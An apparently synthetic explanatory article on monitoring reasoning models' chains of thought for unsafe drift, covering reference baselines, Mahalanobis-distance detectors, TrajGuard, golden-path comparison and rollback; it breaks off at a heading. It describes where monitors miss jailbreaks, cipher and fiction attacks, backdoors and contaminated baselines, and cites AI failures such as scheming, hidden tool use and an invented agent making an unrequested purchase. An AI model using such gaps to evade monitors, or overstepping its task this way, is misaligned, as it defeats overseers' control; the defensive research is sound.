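# Monitoring a model's reasoning steps for unsafe drift, with reference baselines, pruning and rollback

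## What it means to monitor reasoning step by step

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate work, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. The chain of thought can run from a few lines to many thousands of tokens, and it usually contains false starts, checks and changes of plan alongside the parts that lead to the answer. Monitoring it step by step means reading it as the model writes, judging each part, and intervening when the reasoning turns toward harm or away from the assigned task.

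There is some reason to expect the text to be informative because, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), training by reward in effect searches for chains of thought that help a model reach a high-scoring answer. Useful thinking therefore tends to be written down, though a model can also compute things it never writes.

A step-by-step monitor needs a rule for dividing up the reasoning, because a chain of thought has no agreed boundaries between steps. *Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts a new step at every blank line, or after 512 tokens if there is no blank line. *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) treats each sentence as a step. Shorter steps allow an earlier alarm, but a single sentence is often hard to interpret without the sentences around it. In one example from Chan and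 colleagues, the chain of thought describes the requested task as illegal but still leads to harmful instructions, so a step that seems safe does not guarantee a safe outcome.

The trajectory is the whole sequence of reasoning steps. It exists both as text and as hidden states, the vectors of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token. Chan and colleagues record the last layer's vector at the end of every sentence. Anyone who can see the chain of thought can monitor its text, but monitoring hidden states requires access to the running model. Some commercial services return only a summary of the reasoning, or none of it, so an outside monitor has neither the full text nor the hidden states.

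Each new step depends on everything before it. For a prompt Q and steps t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole chain is

P(t₁, …, tₙ | Q) = P(t₁ | Q) × P(t₂ | Q, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | Q, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

A bad step does damage beyond its own content because it becomes part of the input for every later step. A controller can repair the reasoning by deleting the bad step, because the model's next step then no longer builds on it.

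### Two things called unsafe drift

Researchers use "drift" to describe both reasoning that becomes harmful and work that nobody assigned, and a monitor designed to detect one can miss nearly all cases of the other. Reasoning becomes harmful if, for example, a user asks how to clean a bathroom and the model starts considering which household products would poison somebody. A model does unassigned work if it is asked to fix a login bug and starts rewriting unrelated database queries. A content filter would not flag the database changes because nothing in the text is harmful.

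The database case comes from *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), which defines task drift as a change in an agent's governing objective without authorisation from an authenticated source. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by editing files or sending email. Under this definition, a task can expand without drifting, as when an agent updates a related security library while fixing the login bug. This makes drift harder to detect, because the library and the database queries are both new topics, and a measure of topic change alone would not tell them apart.

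Wang and colleagues define unsafe reasoning more broadly. They distinguish "reasoning safety" from content safety, and count a step as unsafe if it misreads the problem, commits a fallacy, miscalculates, loops, deviates from the goal or jumps to a conclusion without support. Calling an arithmetic slip unsafe stretches the word, but attackers can exploit such failures. An attack named BadChain uses corrupted worked examples in the prompt to steer a model toward a wrong answer chosen by the attacker. Three annotators labelled the resulting reasoning chains and classed 91.7% of the errors as deviations from the goal. The attacked questions were grade-school mathematics, and no harmful content was involved.

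The same researchers tested how well existing detectors find the first faulty step, using 600 chains with errors of these six kinds. PIGuard, a classifier built to recognise malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, found that step in 4.67% of chains. A factual-consistency checker found it in 53.5% overall but in only 3% of chains with logical fallacies. Their own monitor, a language model prompted with the six error types, found it in 92%. This is good evidence that a detector does not transfer to errors outside its design, but weaker evidence about guard models trained on harmful content, because the comparison included none.

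Conversely, because the monitor is prompted to evaluate logical correctness, it can miss harmful content. If a user asks for a dangerous procedure and the model works it out accurately, the reasoning stays on task and every inference may be valid. The 92% for hijacked arithmetic therefore can't be used to estimate how often such a monitor would catch harmful content, or vice versa.

### The monitoring loop

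Whichever kind of drift it targets, a complete monitor repeats the same cycle:

1. Divide the output into steps as the model writes it.
2. Score the newest step, usually with the earlier steps as context.
3. Compare the score with a reference, such as the scores of known benign runs.
4. Decide whether the deviation is large enough to raise an alarm.
5. If it is, intervene: stop the model, discard or rewrite the step, or return to an earlier point.
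6. Let the model resume from text that is still acceptable, and keep monitoring.

A system need not implement all of this. Wang and colleagues' monitor reads each step together with the problem and all preceding steps. It returns a verdict with an error type, a confidence value and a quotation of the faulty passage, and halts the model if the verdict is bad. Halting is enough if leaving a question unanswered does little harm. Other systems intervene and let the model continue. SafeThink, the method in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models*, inserts a brief reminder to think safely when the reasoning turns harmful.

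Here is an illustration of the full cycle. The chain and all its scores are invented. A traveller asks an agent which of two trains reaches the city before noon, and the agent happens to have access to the traveller's account. A scorer rates each step from 0 (clearly part of the task) to 1 (clearly outside it). On earlier runs known to be benign, steps averaged 0.10, and that average serves as the reference. The monitor raises an alarm when a step exceeds it by more than 0.40. Without a monitor, the run would go like this:

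| Step | Text | Score | Score minus reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The 8:10 arrives at 10:55. | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| 2 | The 9:40 arrives at 12:20, which is too late. | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 3 | The traveller will want a seat, so look for a saved payment card. | 0.62 | 0.52 |
| 4 | The account has a card that the booking form accepts. | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 5 | Buy a seat on the 8:10. | 0.90 | 0.80 |

A step is labelled unsafe if it serves a goal the traveller did not set. The first unsafe step, called the onset, is step 3. A live monitor raises its alarm there, and the agent never writes steps 4 and 5. The controller deletes step 3 and returns to step 2. The agent then writes a new step 3, "Only the 8:10 arrives before noon". This step scores 0.09, and the agent goes on to answer the question.

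If the alarm threshold is raised from 0.40 to 0.60, step 3, with its deviation of 0.52, no longer triggers the alarm, which comes at step 4 instead. If the controller then goes back only one step, the agent resumes from text that already proposes finding a payment card, and it may well proceed toward the same purchase. The controller should still return to step 2. A monitor that supports rollback therefore has to locate where drift began as well as detect it. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) explicitly sets the rollback target as the step immediately before the earliest misaligned one.

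### Why a check of the final answer falls short

In the unmonitored version of the train example, the agent could finish by telling the traveller to take the 8:10. That answer is correct and harmless, so a reviewer who saw nothing else would approve it without knowing that the agent had already paid for the seat.

In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model's reasoning and answer differ in whether they contain harmful content. They ran fifteen reasoning models, ten with open weights and five available only as commercial services, on about 41,000 prompts each. The prompts came from seven public collections and included direct harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) and unsafe questions from real users. For every prompt, they kept both the reasoning and the answer.

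Two language models, Claude-4.5-Haiku and Gemini-Flash-3, then scored each stage against twenty safety principles, including ones on physical harm, privacy, fraud and medical misinformation. Each principle has its own scale from 1 (no meaningful concern) to 5 (severe violation). The researchers averaged the two models' scores for each principle and counted a stage as unsafe if the highest of the twenty averages was 4 or more.

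Judging the reasoning and the answer separately gives three outcomes besides the one where both are safe. In an "unsafe" case, both are unsafe. In a "leak", the reasoning is unsafe but the answer looks safe. One model, asked how to poison a meal, worked through dosage, taste and detection before it refused. In an "escape", the reasoning is acceptable but the answer is unsafe. The same model, asked for recipes that might exist in a video game, reasoned about the game's setting and then gave instructions for real incendiary and explosive devices.

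The stages disagreed on between 0.05% and 3.68% of prompts, depending on the model. These six models show the range, with the last column adding leaks and escapes:

| Model | Leak (%) | Escape (%) | Stages disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMath-Zero-7B | 3.05 | 0.63 | 3.68 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.57 | 1.69 | 3.26 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.84 | 0.79 | 1.63 |
| Gemini-Pro-3.1 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
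| Claude-Sonnet-4.5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

For the median model, the reasoning and the answer led to different verdicts on 0.37% of prompts. Only four models, all small and open, exceeded 1%. These low rates do not support the idea that models routinely hide dangerous reasoning behind safe-looking answers.

The leak rates are higher as a share of unsafe reasoning than as a share of all prompts. For DeepMath-Zero-7B, each reasoning trace's highest principle score averaged 1.43 on a scale that starts at 1. An unsafe trace scores at least 4, so at most about 14% of the traces can have been unsafe. Leaks, in which unsafe reasoning came before an answer that looked safe, made up 3.05% of all prompts, so they account for at least a fifth of this model's unsafe traces.

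Some of the disagreement may be noise. If the averaged score is 4 for the reasoning and 3.5 for the answer, the case counts as a leak, even though the two stages are almost equally bad. Both judges were also among the fifteen models under test. Li and colleagues compared the judges with three human annotators on 80 samples. On reasoning traces, the judges agreed with the humans slightly more than the humans agreed with one another. This supports the scoring in general, but 80 samples are too few to validate a rate of a few hundredths of a percent. The ordering of the models is probably sound at the top of the table and nearly meaningless at the bottom.

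Average severity was higher in the reasoning than in the answer for all fifteen models, but the largest gap was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. Most prompts drew scores near 1 at both stages, which left little room for the averages to differ.

Whether a leak does any harm depends on who or what reads the reasoning. If users can see it, or if software stores it or passes it to another tool, the dangerous material is exposed even if the model refuses at the end. If nobody sees it, the leak matters mainly as a warning about the model. Escapes are harmful in either case, because the dangerous material is in the answer itself. They outnumbered leaks in six of the fifteen models, including both Claude models and Kimi-K2.5. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would have missed them all, so it also needs to check the answer, as the last step of the trajectory.

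*Chain of Risk* concerns harmful content in single exchanges. The case against checking only the end result is stronger for the other kind of drift. OpenAI built 13 evaluations across 24 environments to test how well a monitor can predict properties of a model's behaviour, including whether the model cheated on a task. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

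Agents that work through several stages have more points at which errors can start. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) simulates agents that can fail while retrieving information, using a tool or composing the answer, and then makes the simulated conditions worse. After the change, the risk was 0.104 under a policy calibrated on the final answer alone and 0.013 under one calibrated on the whole trajectory. The data are synthetic and the simulation was built to include upstream failures, so the numbers illustrate the mechanism but do not estimate how often it occurs in real systems.

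Statistics over many answers can also miss drift. *Recursive Governance* (2026) describes a hypothetical credit agent that steadily approves 73% of applications while its reasons for approving them change. A test on the approval rate would not detect this change, even if applicants could learn to exploit the new reasons.

Guard models built to screen answers can also be run on reasoning, but they tend to be less accurate there. *ReasoningShield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested six moderation tools on answers and reasoning from three commercial models. F1, which combines the share of unsafe items a tool catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was lower on reasoning in all eighteen comparisons, by 0.2 to 35.2 points. Reasoning is harder to screen because it is longer than an answer and full of trial and error, and because a safe conclusion can cause a tool to miss unsafe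 steps before it. Newer tools have narrowed the gap. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 sets of prompt, reasoning and answer, and the best of them scored 86.1% on answers and 84.3% on reasoning.

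## Choosing the reference that reasoning is compared with

In the train example, the monitor compared each step's score with an average of 0.10 from earlier benign runs. Someone had to pick those runs, and a different selection would have made different steps look abnormal. Researchers have built or proposed monitors around five kinds of reference:

| Reference | What it requires | Where it tends to fail |
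|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from benign text | A broad sample of safe text | Harmless text on an unfamiliar subject looks abnormal |
| Hidden states from benign and harmful text | Harmful examples as well as safe ones | New kinds of harm may not resemble the harmful examples |
| Change between layers on clean runs | Hidden states from every layer, a few hundred clean examples | Frequent false alarms; tested on prompts, not on reasoning steps |
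| Approved earlier runs of the same task | A recurring task, human review of the approved runs | One bad run can vanish in an average |
| The task statement | A clear task and a judge able to interpret it | Vague tasks, and tasks that are harmful themselves |

A monitor that sees only the text can use approved runs and the task statement as references. The choice of reference also depends on the kind of drift. "Buy a seat on the 8:10" would fit into any collection of benign text and is wrong only as an answer to the traveller's question, so a general sample of safe text offers little help in catching it. A passage on poisoning a meal, however, would be unusual in most collections, whatever the task.

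### Distance in the space of hidden states

A hidden state in Llama-3-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The hidden states from a set of reference texts form a cloud of points, which is rarely round. Benign text might vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another. Straight-line distance from the centre of the cloud can therefore misjudge how abnormal a new point is, because it treats a displacement of four units the same in every direction, even though a displacement of that size is common in the wide direction and unusual in the narrow one.

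Mahalanobis distance allows for this by measuring displacement relative to the cloud's own spread. For a point x and a reference cloud with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, the distance is

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this amounts to dividing each coordinate's displacement by its standard deviation, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root. If the reference points follow a Gaussian distribution, the negative log-likelihood of a new point equals half the squared distance plus a constant, so more distant points are less probable. *How is BERT surprised?* (2021) uses this relationship to detect odd sentences.

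With harmful examples available, one can fit a second cloud to them and calculate a contrast score:

r(x) = d_B(x) − d_M(x),

where d_B is the distance to the benign centre and d_M the distance to the harmful (malicious) centre. A positive score means that the point lies nearer to the harmful centre.

Here is an invented example in two dimensions. The benign centre is (0, 0) and the harmful centre is (0, 6). Both clouds have a standard deviation of 2 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second, with no correlation. For step A at (4, 0),

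d_B = √[(4/2)² + (0/1)²] = 2 and d_M = √[(4/2)² + (−6/1)²] = √40 ≈ 6.32,

so the contrast score is 2 − 6.32 = −4.32. The same calculation for three more steps gives:

| Step | Position | Distance to benign centre | Distance to harmful centre | Contrast score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 2.00 | 6.32 | −4.32 |
| B | (0, 4) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| C | (0, −4) | 4.00 | 10.00 | −6.00 |
| D | (20, 3) | 10.44 | 10.44 | 0.00 |

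Steps A, B and C are all at a straight-line distance of four units from the benign centre, but B and C have twice A's Mahalanobis distance. A detector fitted only on benign text, with an alarm at a distance of 3, would flag B, C and D. A contrast detector with an alarm at a score of 1 would flag only B. Not flagging C avoids a false alarm if C is a harmless passage on a subject missing from the reference, but if C is a form of harm that nobody had collected, the detector has missed it and given it the safest score of the four. D is far more unusual than the others, yet it scores 0 because it is equally far from both centres. Using harmful examples therefore reduces false alarms but ties the detector to known harms.

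The covariance matrix for real hidden states with 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand examples. Monitors therefore project the hidden states onto fewer dimensions, ignore correlations between dimensions, or use shrinkage, which pulls the estimated matrix toward a simpler one.

### How much safe data can do alone

Fitting the reference only on safe data is appealing because nobody has to foresee the harm. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early version, using models that give systematically wrong answers when the prompt contains the name Bob and normal answers when it contains Alice. The researchers fitted a Gaussian to Alice's easy questions alone, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could separate Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. They chose easy questions because,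 in practice, people may be able to vouch only for easy cases. Anyone who monitors long reasoning faces the same constraint, since the chains that are easiest to certify as safe are probably short and routine.

Later work in this line was discouraging. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) compared Mahalanobis distance with several alternatives, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, two methods that used more elaborate representations of the hidden states performed about as well as Mahalanobis distance on the raw states. The researchers concluded that a model could develop important anomalous behaviour that these methods would not reliably detect.

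In *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on harmful content. They collected about 206,000 safe examples for each of six models and recorded one hidden state per reply, at its last token. The unsafe examples were requests for harmful content, hateful language and jailbreak attacks. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random unsafe example higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the model. A probe trained on labelled unsafe examples reached 0.97 to 0.99.

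The gap widens at a fixed rate of false alarms. On the five larger models, with 5% of safe examples flagged, Mahalanobis distance caught an average of 48% of the unsafe ones and the trained probe caught 94%. Of Chen and colleagues' own methods, the one with the highest average AUROC caught 62%. It represents each hidden state with a few active features out of thousands, groups similar safe examples into clusters, and learns which features matter in each cluster. A new example's score depends on how poorly the nearest cluster's features reconstruct it. This method improves on Mahalanobis distance without any unsafe training data, but it still misses more than a third of unsafe replies of kinds that a trained probe mostly catches.

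Such a comparison favours the probe, because the probe is trained and tested on the same kinds of harm. The reason to use safe-only references is that some failures are not covered by any training set. MAAD, a benchmark of anomaly detection for language models, tests for such failures with seven kinds of misaligned behaviour. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) reports that Mahalanobis distance on hidden states was MAAD's strongest baseline overall. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for MOOD, which appears to be a later version of MAAD, as both have the same four authors and seven failure types.

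To make sure that the failures were new to the monitor, Feng and colleagues trained their own guard model on about 85,000 conversations containing none of the seven. They then added the guard's score to a weighted Mahalanobis distance from the safe training conversations. In each case they set the threshold so that the monitor flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. With a guard built on Gemma 2 9B, the monitors caught these shares of the unsafe conversations:

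| Failure | Guard alone (%) | Guard plus Mahalanobis distance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 64.7 |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8 | 8.5 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 1.8 |
| Scheming | 37.1 | 47.7 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 53.8 |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7 | 87.8 |
| Average of the seven | 31.3 | 38.1 |

Feng and colleagues report higher averages, 38.8% and 44.8%, because theirs also include unsafe conversations of the kind used in training. Distance helped in every row, and the gain for jailbreaks and scheming is large enough to matter. Hidden tool use, in which an assistant acts without telling the user (for example by sending private data to a third party), is the row closest to unassigned work, and even the combined monitor missed more than nine in ten of those cases. The benchmark scores whole conversations, so it does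 not measure how early in a chain of thought a distance would rise. It does suggest that many unfamiliar failures look quite normal in hidden states.

### Benign and harmful references together: TrajGuard

*TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the contrast score to monitor a reply while the model writes it. The researchers observed that a jailbreak prompt's hidden states often lie close to those of benign prompts because the prompt disguises the request. The disguise is hard to keep up once the model begins to write concrete instructions, and the hidden states then move toward those of openly malicious requests.

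The researchers built the two reference regions using only hidden states from instructions, 8,000 benign and 10,000 malicious. They left out harmful replies because models refuse many malicious requests, so such replies are often missing or cut short. The monitor therefore compares the model's writing with users' requests, and these two kinds of text could differ for reasons unrelated to safety.

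The researchers chose eight layers using jailbreaks whose prompts and attack templates did not appear in the main test. For each layer, they measured the smallest random push that would move a jailbreak's hidden state out of the harmful region, and they kept the layers with the smallest values. They then reduced each hidden state to 64 dimensions and fitted the two Gaussians with shrinkage. The method, which Liu and colleagues call training-free, avoids training a classifier but needs thousands of labelled instructions and some known attacks.

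During generation, the monitor goes through the following sequence for each token:

1. Calculate the contrast score in each of the eight layers.
2. Average the scores within each layer over a window of eight tokens, leaving out the extremes.
3. Average the eight layers to obtain one score.
4. Add 20% of that score to 80% of the running score from the token before.
5. If the running score stays above the threshold for three tokens in a row, pause and consult a language-model judge.

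The monitored model also serves as the judge and is prompted to classify the partial reply as safe or unsafe. An "unsafe" verdict ends the reply. After a "safe" verdict, the running score resets to zero and the model continues, so the same harmless passage does not keep triggering alarms. Liu and colleagues define the distance without the square root in one place and with it in another. The sign of the contrast score is the same either way, but a threshold calibrated for one version will not work for the other.

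The main test used 100 harmful requests and twelve kinds of jailbreak attack on four models. The table gives the average attack success rate, with GPT-4o judging success. Qwen3Guard is a guard model that served as one of the comparison defences:

| Model | No defence (%) | Qwen3Guard (%) | TrajGuard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57 | 8 | 4 |
| Mistral-7B | 75 | 9 | 10 |
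| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 8 | 5 |

TrajGuard cut the success rate sharply on all four models and beat the guard model, Qwen3Guard, on three of them. However, Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3Guard only on the prompts. The comparison supports their claim that the reply carries information missing from the prompt, but it doesn't show whether using hidden states works better than having a guard model read the reply as it appears.

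TrajGuard's average results also hide a weakness against attacks that put the request into a cipher. Averaged over the four models, these attacks succeeded 29% of the time without a defence and 14% of the time with TrajGuard. When the researchers replaced the default judge with a guard model fine-tuned on cipher and nested-fiction attacks, the success rate of cipher attacks fell to between 4% and 10%, depending on the model. Only the judge had changed, so the distance score must have flagged many of the missed attacks before the default judge dismissed them.

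For most attacks, the monitor stopped the reply after about 18 to 33 tokens. For DeepInception, an attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction, it took about 86. The researchers report a generation limit of 128 new tokens. With that limit, the reply had reached two thirds of its maximum length before the monitor stopped it, and might already have included some usable harmful content.

The added delay was 5.2 milliseconds per token on Vicuna-7B, compared with 42.8 for Qwen3Guard. In a separate test, the full system took 189.9 milliseconds per reply, the system without the judge took 0.8, and a version that drops the distance score and consults the judge every 40 tokens took 750.2. The judge accounts for nearly all of the full system's time, and the distance score saves time by reducing how often the judge is called.

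The judge also prevents nearly all the false positives. The false-positive rate on benign prompts was 18.4% when the distance score could end a reply by itself and 1.0% with the judge, the same as for the version that consults the judge at fixed intervals. In TrajGuard, the distance to the reference serves as a low-compute filter that triggers the judge, and the results don't support using it to make the final decision.

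Liu and colleagues state a false-positive rate below 1.5%, but their table for benign prompts lists increases over the rate with no defence. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that resemble dangerous ones, the rate with no defence is already 37.0%, presumably because Vicuna-7B refuses many of them by itself. TrajGuard adds 1.5 points, which appears to bring the total to 38.5%. This increase is small, and smaller than for any guard model in the comparison, but someone asking such questions would still fail to get an answer more than a third of the time. On ordinary instructions, the rate was zero with and without TrajGuard.

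The four models in the main test are chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that answer without long reasoning. An appendix adds Qwen3-32B, where average attack success with TrajGuard was again about 5% if the table uses the same scale as the main results. (The accompanying text gives 0.05%, apparently by treating the fraction as a percentage.) This is some evidence that TrajGuard works on larger models, but we can't infer from replies of around a hundred tokens how the running score would behave over a chain of thought, which may run to thousands of tokens and contain passages that discuss a danger in order to avoid it.

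### References that cancel out the subject

Two chains of thought about the same chemistry problem will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a chain about poetry, even if one of the chemistry chains is dangerous. A reference made from mixed texts therefore includes differences of subject as well as the difference the monitor is meant to detect. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026) deal with this in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* by comparing runs on the same problem.

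They target mistakes in reasoning, not harm. They sampled several solutions to each problem and kept the problems that had at least one correct and one incorrect solution. For individual attention heads, the components of a layer that carry information between tokens, they subtracted the average output in the correct solutions from the average in the incorrect ones. This removes what the two sets share because they concern the same problem. They used these differences across many problems to extract a few directions in which incorrect solutions tend to differ from correct ones.

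At each new token, the monitor measures how far a head's output has moved from the average of correct solutions along those directions only. If the movement exceeds a high percentile of the values seen in correct solutions, the method removes that component from the head's output and generation continues. On the MATH-500 benchmark, accuracy rose from 47.8% to 53.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 61.4% to 64.8% for a small Gemma 4 model. The 95% confidence intervals for the Gemma result overlap heavily (57.2 to 65.6 without the correction, 60.6 to 69.0 with it). For Llama, 53.0% was the best result among the settings tried. The others gave between 49.2% and 50.2%, which are gains of 1.4 to 2.4 points.

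The pairing could also work for safety wherever a model answers the same prompt safely on some attempts and unsafely on others. However, it is imprecise because the researchers label a whole solution by its final answer, so the "incorrect" average includes the sound steps before the mistake. An "unsafe" average would likewise include any harmless steps at the start of unsafe chains, unless someone labelled where each chain became unsafe.

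Another way to reduce the influence of the topic is to look at how the hidden state changes between layers. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, assume that the hidden state changes smoothly from layer to layer in normal processing, whereas a malicious input causes an abrupt change. For every layer ℓ, they calculate the difference δ = h_(ℓ+1) − h_ℓ between successive hidden states. They compare each coordinate of δ with its mean and standard deviation on 200 clean examples. This is a Mahalanobis distance that ignores correlations between coordinates, which makes such a small sample workable. They then combine the layers' scores into one using a second Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between the scores.

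The method did well against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training. It left average attack success at 0.9% on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.7% on Gemma-2-9B, but flagged about 15% of clean inputs on both, where Min and colleagues had aimed for 10%. The method is quick because it runs only once, on the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. In its present form it can't monitor reasoning, because if the prompt looks innocent and unsafe drift begins at step 12, the check has already run. One could apply the same formula at the end of each step, with clean reasoning steps as the reference, but the published tests do not cover this, and a 15% false alarm rate would be a much bigger problem if the check ran at every step.

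### Approved runs and the task itself

Many agents do the same job over and over, and for them the most relevant reference is the job done properly. *Recursive Governance* proposes a "golden path" for each agent. An embedding model, which turns text into a vector so that texts with similar meanings lie close together, converts the chain of thought from each approved run into one vector of fixed length. The average of these vectors, scaled to length 1, is the golden path g. The monitor compares it with the average p of the agent's most recent runs:

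D = 1 − (g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖).

D is 0 if the two averages point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The approved runs must cover the documented range of tasks, including edge cases and adversarial inputs, and their vectors must not be too scattered. An agent in the highest risk tier needs at least 500 approved runs. People must read at least 10% of the chains and mark them as acceptable reasoning. If D exceeds a threshold, a person reviews a sample of recent chains. If D exceeds 1.5 times the threshold, or stays above the threshold for too long, the system takes the agent offline.

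The threshold depends on the sizes of the samples. In the simulation, the golden path averages 500 runs and the recent window only 100, so the window is noisier. A threshold set by comparing two halves of the 500 approved runs was too tight, because both halves are less noisy than the real window. It flagged about 90% of high-tier agents whose behaviour had not changed, instead of the intended 5%. With a threshold based on samples of 500 and 100 drawn from the approved runs, the monitor passed all ten unchanged agents and flagged all seven with artificial drift. This test used synthetic vectors with a large displacement, so it checks the arithmetic but provides little evidence about real chains of thought.

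Because the method compares averages, it can detect a gradual change in how an agent works but not one bad run. Suppose 99 of the last 100 runs match the golden path exactly and one is at right angles to it. D is then about 0.00005, far below the simulated thresholds of around 0.02 for high-tier agents. Even if all the deviant runs pointed the same way, it would take about 17 of them to reach the threshold. To stop a single run, a monitor would have to compare that run's steps with the corresponding steps of approved runs. Matching the steps is difficult because two sound solutions may do the same things in a different order.

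The task statement can serve as the reference from the first step of the first run, because it requires no collected examples. Wang and colleagues' monitor reads each step alongside the problem, and in *Recursive Governance*, human reviewers compare flagged chains with the agent's registered scope. In the train example, the request to find out which train arrives before noon is enough to show that a purchase is out of place.

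Turning that comparison into a number is harder. The login-bug example showed that similarity of topic is not an adequate measure, so a person or an automated judge has to decide whether a step serves the task. A vague request such as "sort out my travel" doesn't settle which steps serve it. The monitor also needs a separate reference for harmful content, because dangerous steps can fit a harmful task perfectly.

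### How the calibration set defines what is abnormal

Distance from a set of examples measures unfamiliarity, so the examples determine what counts as familiar. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, a language missing from their reference. The guard model alone flagged none of the translations, but with Mahalanobis distance added, the monitor flagged 98.4% of them. The same threshold flagged 1% of safe conversations of the original kind.

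Chen and colleagues found a similar failure with two benign English datasets that were absent from their safe sample. AUROC for one of their detectors fell to between 0.27 and 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, which means the detector tended to rate safe material as more suspicious than unsafe material. Safe questions on more sensitive topics can also trigger extra checks, even without a new language or dataset. TrajGuard's distance score triggered 0.06 judge calls per query on ordinary instructions but 0.47 on the safe questions in XSTest.

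A little data from the new domain can restore much of the detector's lost performance. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the reference cut Feng and colleagues' false-positive rate on Swahili from 98.4% to 7.6% and left the average detection rate unchanged. Chen and colleagues adjusted the same detector's scores within each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new benign data, which raised its AUROC to at least 0.96 on every model. This second method loses the original advantage of not needing unsafe examples. Both methods require someone to notice the new domain and confirm that it is harmless.

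The drawback of a broader reference is that more things count as normal, including some that an attacker may exploit. Min and colleagues tested whether their monitor could detect malicious code inserted into the material a model was processing. The monitor caught all of it when the reference examples came from an email assistant. When they came from an assistant for programming questions, where code is common, it caught 43% on Llama-3-8B but still caught 100% on the larger Qwen2.5-14B. This is a reason to fit a separate reference for each job where there are enough examples.

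Unusual but valid reasoning is harder to accommodate than a new domain, because there may be no set of similar examples to add. A model may solve a problem with a method that no approved run used, assume something false to refute it, or describe a danger at length while reasoning about why it should refuse. Each of these can lie far from the benign centre, and the description of a danger may also lie close to the harmful centre. In the golden-path proposal, a reviewer examines moderate deviations before anything is shut down, much as TrajGuard relies on its judge.

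Contamination causes the opposite problem by making harmful reasoning look familiar. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that 5% of the supposedly benign points come from the harmful cloud around (0, 6). The mean of the second coordinate moves from 0 to 0.3, and its standard deviation grows from 1 to about 1.65. The distance of step B, at (0, 4), from the benign centre falls from 4.00 to (4 − 0.3) / 1.65, or about 2.25, so it no longer triggers the alarm at 3. Most of the change comes from the larger standard deviation, so checking that the mean looks sensible would not reveal the problem.

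Something close to this happened in Min and colleagues' tests. Two of their 56 backdoored models behaved as if triggered even on clean inputs, so the "clean" reference already contained the misbehaviour. About 77% of attacks on those two models got past the monitor. The researchers left both out of their main averages. Including them raises average attack success from 4.2% to 9.4% on Llama-3-8B and from 1.3% to 6.8% on Qwen2.5-14B. A reference drawn from a model's own output can contain that model's misbehaviour, which is a good reason to have people read part of the sample.

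Even a clean and broad reference must be rebuilt when the model changes. A new version may represent the same sentence by a different hidden state, so the means, covariances, choice of layers and thresholds all need to be worked out again. Text-based references are less directly affected, but a new version may phrase its reasoning differently and so move away from the golden path even if its behaviour is unchanged. *Recursive Governance* proposes suspending an agent as soon as its underlying model changes, discarding the golden path and recent runs, and reinstating the agent only after it passes validation with a new baseline. It also requires a new baseline when the embedding model changes. For an agent in the highest tier, each update requires at least 500 new runs, with people reading at least 50 of them, and an organisation that uses a commercial model does not control when that model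 is updated.

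## Scoring the text of each step

If a monitor can read only the written reasoning, some model has to turn that text into a score. Three kinds of model can do this:

| Scorer | What it reads | What it returns | What it treats as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | The problem and the solution so far | Probability that a step is correct | Mistakes, usually in mathematics |
| Streaming guard model | The user's request and the text so far | Safe or unsafe, often with a type of harm | Harmful content |
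| Prompted verifier | The task, all steps so far and written instructions | A verdict with an explanation | Whatever the instructions define |

The process reward model, the guard model and the verifier do not need a collection of earlier runs. The reference baseline for the first two is implicit in their labelled training examples. The verifier's baseline is the task statement and the instructions.

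### Process reward models

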